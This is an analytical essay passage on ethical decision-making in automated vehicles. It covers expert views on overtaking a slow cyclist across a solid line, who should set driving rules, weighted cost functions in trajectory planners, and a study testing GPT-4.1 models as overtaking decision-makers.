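These principles deal only with risk, but the law, comfort and time also matter in ordinary driving. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts how a car should handle these considerations together. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry, and their fields included motion planning, ethics, psychology and law. All but one were in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain.

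The experts watched a video in which an automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. It may not cross the solid double yellow lines into the opposite lane, which is empty, and no safe passing zone is in sight. The researchers asked the experts what would happen next and why.

The researchers had drawn up 13 categories of reasons from answers to earlier, more general questions about what a car should consider. These included safety, obeying the law, efficiency, comfort, fairness, the environment, local customs, and whether the public would accept the car's behaviour. They then sorted the experts' comments about the cyclist into the same categories.

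Experts who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly mentioned the law and safety. Several others expected the human to take control and overtake to avoid being late. But when the experts talked about what the car *should* do, only one, the specialist in law, explicitly said it should stay behind. At least six said it should overtake, even though this might break the law. They thought a car crawling behind a bicycle would hold up traffic, annoy its passenger, increase emissions and make the cyclist nervous.

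Suryana and colleagues infer an order of priority from these answers. Safety comes first and is not negotiable. Efficiency, comfort, smooth interaction with other people and public acceptance come second. Obeying the law is the default, but may give way to more important aims. They propose three matching guidelines: always put safety first, prefer practical solutions if these are fully safe, and allow limited departures from the law when obeying it would defeat a higher value.

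This ranking is inferred rather than given by the experts. The researchers did ask them to rank the interests of the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker, but left those answers for a later paper. The order is also rough. The paper describes one expert as a principled supporter of strict rule-following but also lists the same expert among those who favoured overtaking.

Experts cited safety both for staying behind and for overtaking, so "safety first" does not fully settle what the car should do. Staying behind avoids a risky manoeuvre, while overtaking ends a situation that may make other drivers impatient. If safety were non-negotiable, the car could never accept even a tiny extra risk to save its passenger ten minutes. One expert made this point, saying that a car required to avoid all risk might not move at all. The experts seem to want the car to accept small risks for good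 reasons, which again raises the question of how small the risks should be and whose reasons should count.

The study is most useful as evidence that a sensible person might want a car to break a traffic rule. It can't show that the car should, since 18 experts do not represent cyclists. Changing the rule may be a better solution. One British expert believed that overtaking would be legal in Britain, because drivers there may cross the line to pass a cyclist going slower than 10 miles per hour. Where such an exception applies, the car can do what is practical without breaking the law.

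### Who should choose?

Owners have a claim to choose because they are taking the trip and bear some of its risk. Himmelreich discusses letting people adjust how their car drives, perhaps for a fee, so that someone late for a meeting could hurry. But other people would bear much of the risk. Himmelreich also cites a finding that people want cars to be moral, except when they are riding in them. Owners should therefore control things that mainly affect the people in the car, such as a gentler ride or a scenic route, but not how much room to give a cyclist.

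Carmakers know best what their software can do, and can test a change before sending it to every car. They will make some of these choices regardless of who sets the rules, because no law can specify every movement of a steering wheel. Goodall notes that US federal guidelines asked developers to consider ethics in 2016 but dropped this in 2017, which left any specific standards to the industry. But carmakers have a commercial reason to favour the people inside the car over pedestrians, because passengers are their customers.

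Experts can spot consequences that others miss, such as damages law rewarding careless driving in poor areas. They can also defend an unpopular principle, as the German commission did. But they have no special authority over how many minutes of delay a pedestrian's safety is worth, and they are not always impartial. The commission's members included a Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research and development.

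The best argument for following public opinion is that everyone who uses a street is exposed to the risk, so everyone should have a say. The Moral Machine shows the danger of basing rules directly on survey answers. People answered in seconds, without hearing from anyone who disagreed, and a decent society would be embarrassed to put some of their preferences into law.

Himmelreich argues that the choice is political, because people disagree deeply about values and still have to share the roads. This is a reason to let legislators choose. They can hear from cyclists as well as carmakers, bind every company to the same rules, protect unpopular minorities, and be voted out if they get it wrong. But they are slow, companies lobby them, and they write laws in general terms, so a law requiring cars to be "safe" leaves whoever writes the software to decide what that means in practice.

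That is a good reason for legislators not to work alone, but they seem the right people to set the main limits: which personal characteristics a car must ignore, how much risk it may impose on someone outside it, and when it may cross a line on the road. With experts' help, regulators can then turn these limits into tests, and carmakers can decide how to pass them. For the cyclist on the yellow-lined road, a legislature could allow overtaking below a certain speed, a regulator could specify how much clear road the car must detect first, and the carmaker would have to show that its sensors can detect that far.

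## Putting human reasons into the vehicle's planner

A legislature can allow cars to cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist, but engineers still have to program the car to do so at the right moments. They do this in the planner, the part of the software that calculates the car's path over the next few seconds.

### How a planner chooses a path

A typical planner generates candidate paths, such as slowing down, continuing straight or moving half a metre to the left. It calculates a penalty score for each path and passes the one with the lowest score to the controller, which steers and brakes to follow it. A moment later, the planner repeats the process with new sensor data.

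The cost is usually a weighted sum. The planner used by Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, adds up four terms:

cost = *w*₁ × length + *w*₂ × lack of smoothness + *w*₃ × closeness to obstacles + *w*₄ × use of forbidden areas

The weights determine how much of one thing the car will give up for another. With a very large *w*₄, the car will wait behind a parked van rather than cross a solid line. With a small *w*₄, it will cross the line to shorten its path slightly. So even a planner designed without ethics in mind contains a decision about how much traffic law matters.

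An engineer who wants the car to respect a further value, such as a cyclist's comfort, can add it in three places:

- As a hard rule, which removes paths before the planner compares costs. If the rule is never to pass a cyclist with less than 1.5 metres to spare, no amount of saved time can outweigh it. But if every path breaks the rule, the planner has nothing left to choose from.
- As a weighted term in the cost, so that a closer pass costs more. Enough saved time can then make up for a closer pass.
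- As a check on the result. A separate program examines the path that the planner has chosen and can demand another.

### A planner that divides risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that combines a hard rule with weighted terms to divide risk fairly among road users. The planner estimates the risk each candidate path poses to each person nearby by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. If the risk changes along the path, it uses the highest value.

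The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the chance of serious injury, which the researchers estimated from American crash records. Harm depends on which part of the vehicle is hit, whether the person is inside a vehicle, and how much the crash would change their speed.

The planner calculates how much a collision would change each party's speed by multiplying the closing speed by the other party's share of their combined mass. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist from behind at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6, so the planner treats the collision as far more harmful to the cyclist. The calculation leaves out age and sex, which keeps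 it within Germany's Rule 9.

The hard rule is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner may choose a path above this limit only if it has no valid alternative, and it then ignores comfort and travel time and minimises the risk cost alone. In normal driving, it adds comfort and travel time to a risk cost with four parts:

| Part | What it does to the cost |
|---|---|
| Overall risk | Adds the average risk to everyone involved |
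| Equality | Adds the average difference in risk between each pair of people |
| Worst-off | Adds the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | Gives less weight to the risk of people who helped to create the danger |

We can try the first two parts on the three plans for passing a cyclist and a pedestrian on a narrow street. Plan A gave the passenger a risk of 1, the cyclist 8 and the pedestrian 1. Plan B gave each of them 6, and Plan C gave them 3, 5 and 4 in the same order.

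| Plan | Average risk | Average difference | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| B | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 4.0 | 1.3 | 5.3 |

If overall risk and equality had equal weight, the planner would choose C. It would choose A only if overall risk had more than five times the weight of equality. If equality had more than one and a half times the weight of overall risk, the planner would choose B, even though everyone is safer under C. Somebody therefore has to keep the weight on equality low enough to avoid pointless harm.

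The responsibility part is the most controversial. The planner gives less weight, but never zero, to a pedestrian who breaks the rules by running into the road. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage people from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop, but they admit that the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. The planner also gives slightly less weight to cars and lorries, even when they are driven well, because their mass makes them dangerous to others.

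The researchers compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which considered only the risk to the car, and a standard one, which did not calculate risk at all. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility part. In a comparison of the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one did, while adding little risk for the car's occupants.

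That result is partly to be expected, since a planner that minimises other people's estimated risk should score well on that measure. The simulated crashes are a better test, and there the ethical and selfish planners caused similar amounts of harm to other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between estimated risk and actual harm in the simulations to the small number of crashes and to inaccuracies in the risk model. They weighted every principle equally for the test, and think that society should decide the real weights.

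*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) builds on this work by using the first three parts of the risk cost to train a driving system by trial and error, so the principles shape what the system learns. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that Geisslinger's planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. For example, the planner may have an exact path for overtaking through another driver's blind spot, but that driver does not know where the car is going.

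They also say that the earlier planner ignores differences in how badly each party would be hurt. That claim seems wrong, because the planner's harm calculation uses the masses of both parties. They are right that it ignores what other people can predict about the car. Their own planner estimates each risk twice, once from the car's perspective and once from the other road user's, and minimises the average.

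In 683 simulated scenarios, this lowered the estimated risk cost for each other road user by 8% to 22% and raised the car's own by 7% to 9%, compared with a planner that used only the car's perspective. A planner that used only other people's perspectives did worst overall, because it put so much risk on the car. In one example, the car merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a wider gap when they could not. But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, since models of what people expect from an automated car are still at an early stage.

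### When should the car reconsider?

Risk is only one of the things people care about on the road. Suryana and colleagues' supervision framework also covers delay, comfort and the law, and it checks the result. They tested it on a car stuck behind a cyclist on a narrow road, where overtaking means entering the oncoming lane.

The framework gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of three people, with 1 meaning that the car's behaviour fully satisfies their reasons:

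- The driver's score falls once the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist.
- The cyclist's score falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays there for more than 5 seconds.
- The lawmaker's score falls as the car moves further over the centre line.

If any score drops below 0.7, the planner has to look for a new path. It can then temporarily reduce the penalty for entering forbidden areas, which lets it consider paths that cross the line.

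In simulation, the car without this check followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the check, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car overtook, returned to its lane, and arrived after 18 seconds.

Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the check detects a conflict but does not resolve it. On their scoring curve, the lawmaker's score also falls below 0.7 once the car is about 1.8 metres over the line. A wide overtake could therefore set off the same alarm as waiting behind the cyclist, and the planner would still need a way to choose between them.

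### Scoring the alternatives

A second framework, from Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, gives each path a total score, and the highest score wins:

*S*(*T*) = *B*(*w*) × Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *F*ᵢⱼ(*T*, *E*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *T* | The candidate path |
| *S*(*T*) | Its total score |
| *i* | A person whose reasons count, such as the cyclist |
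| *w*ᵢ | The weight of that person; all the people's weights add up to 1 |
| *j* | One of that person's reasons, such as safety |
| αᵢⱼ | The weight of that reason for that person; each person's reasons add up to 1 |
| *E* | The movements of the other road users |
| *F*ᵢⱼ(*T*, *E*) | How well the path satisfies the reason, from 0 to 1, averaged over the whole path |
| *B*(*w*) | A balance factor, which is 1 if everyone has equal weight and 0 if anyone has none |

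The two sums (Σ) mean that the framework first combines each person's reasons into one score and then combines the people.

The balance factor is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. However, it depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number. It can mark a set of weights as unfair, but as long as everyone has some weight, it cannot change which path the planner chooses.

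Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, and the other lane is empty. The car can stay behind, pass close while crossing the line only a little, or pass wide by moving well into the other lane. To keep the arithmetic simple, each person has one reason. The passenger wants to save time, the cyclist wants to feel safe, and the lawmaker wants cars to stay on their side of the line. The scores below are invented.

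| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Lawmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Pass close | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Pass wide | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If each of the three people has a weight of ⅓, staying behind scores (0.2 + 0.5 + 1.0) ÷ 3, or 0.57. Passing close scores 0.63 and passing wide scores 0.73, so the car passes wide.

Now raise the lawmaker's weight to 0.6 and divide the rest equally between the other two. Leaving out the balance factor, the scores become:

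- Stay behind: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.74
- Pass close: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.66
- Pass wide: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60

The car now stays behind the cyclist, although nothing on the road has changed. It switches from passing wide to staying behind when the lawmaker's weight reaches about 0.48. The car can also pass close if the cyclist's weight is only 0.1 and the other two share the rest.

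Hard rules would give different results. If the car may never cross a solid line, it has to stay behind, regardless of the weights. If every person's score must be at least 0.7, as in the supervision framework, all three paths fail.

Suryana and colleagues simulated a similar case, with a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on an empty road with a limit of 30 km/h. They compared staying behind with overtaking at a small, medium or large distance. With equal weights, overtaking at a small distance scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, but small changes in the weights could abruptly change which option scored highest.

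The path that passed closest to the cyclist scored best, which should worry cyclists. One likely reason is that the framework averages each score over the whole path. On its scoring curve, a car one metre from the cyclist gets about 0.25 for the cyclist's safety. If this lasts for two seconds of a 20-second path and the rest scores 1, the average is still 0.93, even though those two seconds are just as dangerous. Geisslinger's planner avoids this problem by using the highest risk at any moment, and a scoring framework could use the lowest safety score.

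### A model with no weights to inspect

Some newer driving systems are built on vision-language models, which take in images and text and can produce both a decision and an explanation. These models have no separate cost function, so any trade-off between obeying the law and avoiding delay is spread through their learned parameters, and an engineer cannot look up how much weight the law gets. The engineer can instead change the input and see whether the model's decisions change.

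Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) use this method in *CARE-Drive*. They tested three general-purpose models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions mini and nano, and left out newer ones such as GPT-5.2 because of cost and limited access. Each model received a still image from a driving simulator, with a car behind a cyclist at a double solid line. The image came with a written description that included the speeds, the distance to the cyclist and whether another vehicle was following. Each model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind.

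In the basic version of the instructions, the researchers told the model only that it was making decisions for an automated vehicle. In the other version, they added a policy based on the 13 categories of reasons that Suryana and colleagues had drawn from their interviews with experts. The policy required the model to always put avoiding physical harm first and to weigh the other reasons against each other. In some prompts, the researchers also told the model to reason step by step, or to work through the benefits and risks of both options before choosing.

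In the first scene, the other lane was empty and the car had been behind the cyclist for 24 seconds. The table shows how many times out of 30 each model chose to overtake.

| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role and reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Role and reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Role and reasons, comparing both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

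Without the reasons, no model ever overtook, even when told to reason step by step or compare the options. Adding the reasons clearly changed the decisions of the two larger models. But the prompts included either all 13 categories of reasons or none, so the experiment cannot show which ones made the difference.

The researchers treated overtaking as the right answer because experts had favoured it in the earlier study. They then chose the prompt that produced this answer most reliably, which had GPT-4.1 compare both options. Some of the agreement therefore comes from how they selected the prompt.

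With this prompt and no limit on the length of its answer, GPT-4.1 overtook in 77% of runs on the empty road and 93% when the researchers added an oncoming car 8.5 seconds from collision, which is hard to reconcile with good judgement. When they asked for only a few sentences, it overtook in 97% of runs without the oncoming car and 0% with it. The researchers count the 93% as agreement with the experts, but the experts had watched a video in which the opposite lane was empty. The long answers also took nearly 20 seconds on average, far longer than the 8.5 seconds available.

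For the main experiment, the researchers kept the image with the oncoming car, varied five things in the text, and ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times. They fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of each change on its own. The baseline has an oncoming car 1.7 seconds from collision, nobody behind, no hurry, 12 seconds spent behind the cyclist and no limit on the explanation.

| Change from the starting point | Estimated chance of overtaking |
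|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds from collision | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

(These estimates are rough. In the actual runs, GPT-4.1 almost never overtook when the oncoming car was 1.7 seconds away.)

The effect of the oncoming car makes sense, because a bigger gap makes overtaking safer. Suryana and colleagues compare the effect of the vehicle behind to the social pressure human drivers feel. This may be realistic, but being followed is a poor reason to pull out in front of oncoming traffic. They had expected a passenger's hurry to make overtaking more likely, but it made it less likely. Spending longer behind the cyclist had no significant effect, although the experts had mentioned both the delay and the cyclist's discomfort.

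Limiting the number of sentences in the model's explanations had the largest effect, cutting the odds of overtaking by a factor of about 66. Varying the gap in traffic across its whole range raised the odds by a factor of only about 20. A limit on explanation length is not a reason for or against overtaking, so a system whose decisions depend so heavily on it is not reliably tracking human reasons, even if it also responds to some of them.

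The researchers also connected GPT-4.1 to a simulated car, using short explanations so that the answers came in time. It consistently overtook on the empty road and stayed behind when a car was coming. This shows that a planner could carry out the model's decisions, but the test covered only two scenes.

### Do the weights hide moral choices?

Critics of ethical planners worry that a formula makes moral decisions look like engineering. *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) is an early criticism of Geisslinger's planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other, as overall risk and equality do in the choice between Plans A and B. The weights then determine which plan the vehicle chooses, and a passenger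 or pedestrian would not know them.

Defenders can answer that every planner must make these trade-offs, and that writing down the weights at least lets people object to them. Suryana and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also work backwards from a car's choices to the weights that would explain them, without seeing the company's source code. This would help only up to a point, because many sets of weights produce the same choice. In the cyclist example, a regulator who saw the car pass wide could infer only that the lawmaker's weight was below about 0.48, even if they knew the other two weights were equal.

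Publishing the weights would also leave some moral choices hidden in the scores. Crossing a solid line is normally prohibited, but on the scoring curve in both frameworks, a car 1.5 metres over the line still gets 0.74 for obeying the law. Whoever chose that curve treated crossing the line as fairly minor. Suryana and colleagues recognise that others, such as police officers, might see compliance as all or nothing.

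The driver's score raises a different problem because it is based on how impatient people become when stuck. Impatience is a motive to overtake, but Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that a system should track normative reasons. Whether there is good reason to overtake depends on the consequences of the delay. Ten seconds matter more to someone taking a bleeding friend to hospital than to someone going home to watch television, but the curve gives both drivers the same score for the same delay.

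A weighted sum also assumes that safety, time and legality can be measured on a common scale, which Kozlovski doubts. In the thesis, Suryana partly accepts this objection, concluding from the expert interviews that human reasons depend on context and do not work as isolated cost terms. Hard limits, such as a minimum passing distance, can help by removing some considerations from the sum.

Companies could also publish how the weights make a car behave, such as whether it waits 10 seconds or two minutes behind a cyclist before crossing a solid line, and how much room it leaves. Many more people could judge that behavior than could say whether a lawmaker's weight of 0.48 is too high.

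### Is responding to a prompt enough?

The first worry about using a vision-language model is that the reasons in its explanations may not be the ones that affect its decision. In the robustness tests, all 360 explanations included the fact that crossing the line was illegal, whether or not the model then overtook, so nobody could have predicted the decision by reading them. Manalu and colleagues similarly found that the text some driving models generate is only loosely connected to their driving.

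Suryana and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking at decisions instead of explanations. They changed the instructions and kept the scene fixed, so the jump from 0 to 30 overtakes is good evidence that the added text changed what GPT-4.1 did. The jump does not show that the model weighed the reasons in the text, because the policy may simply have permitted it to break a rule it would otherwise have followed. Researchers could test this by rewriting the policy so that the same reasons favoured staying behind, then checking whether the decisions changed accordingly. Removing one reason at a time would also help. Suryana and colleagues say their results do not establish that the model uses the reasons internally.

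Even a model that did weigh the reasons in a prompt might fail to track them on the road, because tracking also depends on detecting the relevant facts, and the researchers supplied most of those in words. The image was the same whether the oncoming car was 1.7 or 8.5 seconds away, and the vehicle behind appeared only in the text. A real car would have to work out these facts from its sensors while moving, in far less than 20 seconds, and turn its decision into steering and braking.

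The experiment is therefore more useful for finding faults than for approving a system. A model that responds badly when told in plain words that a passenger is in a hurry is unlikely to do better when it has to detect the hurry itself. But a model that passed every test of this kind would still have to be shown to work with live sensors.

An engineer could also add a separate check on the path that such a model proposes. Both of the 2025 frameworks evaluate paths regardless of how a planner produced them, so they could in principle reject a close pass proposed by a vision-language model. The check would need its own reliable estimate of the cyclist's position, since it would otherwise give a close pass a good score when the car had overestimated the gap.
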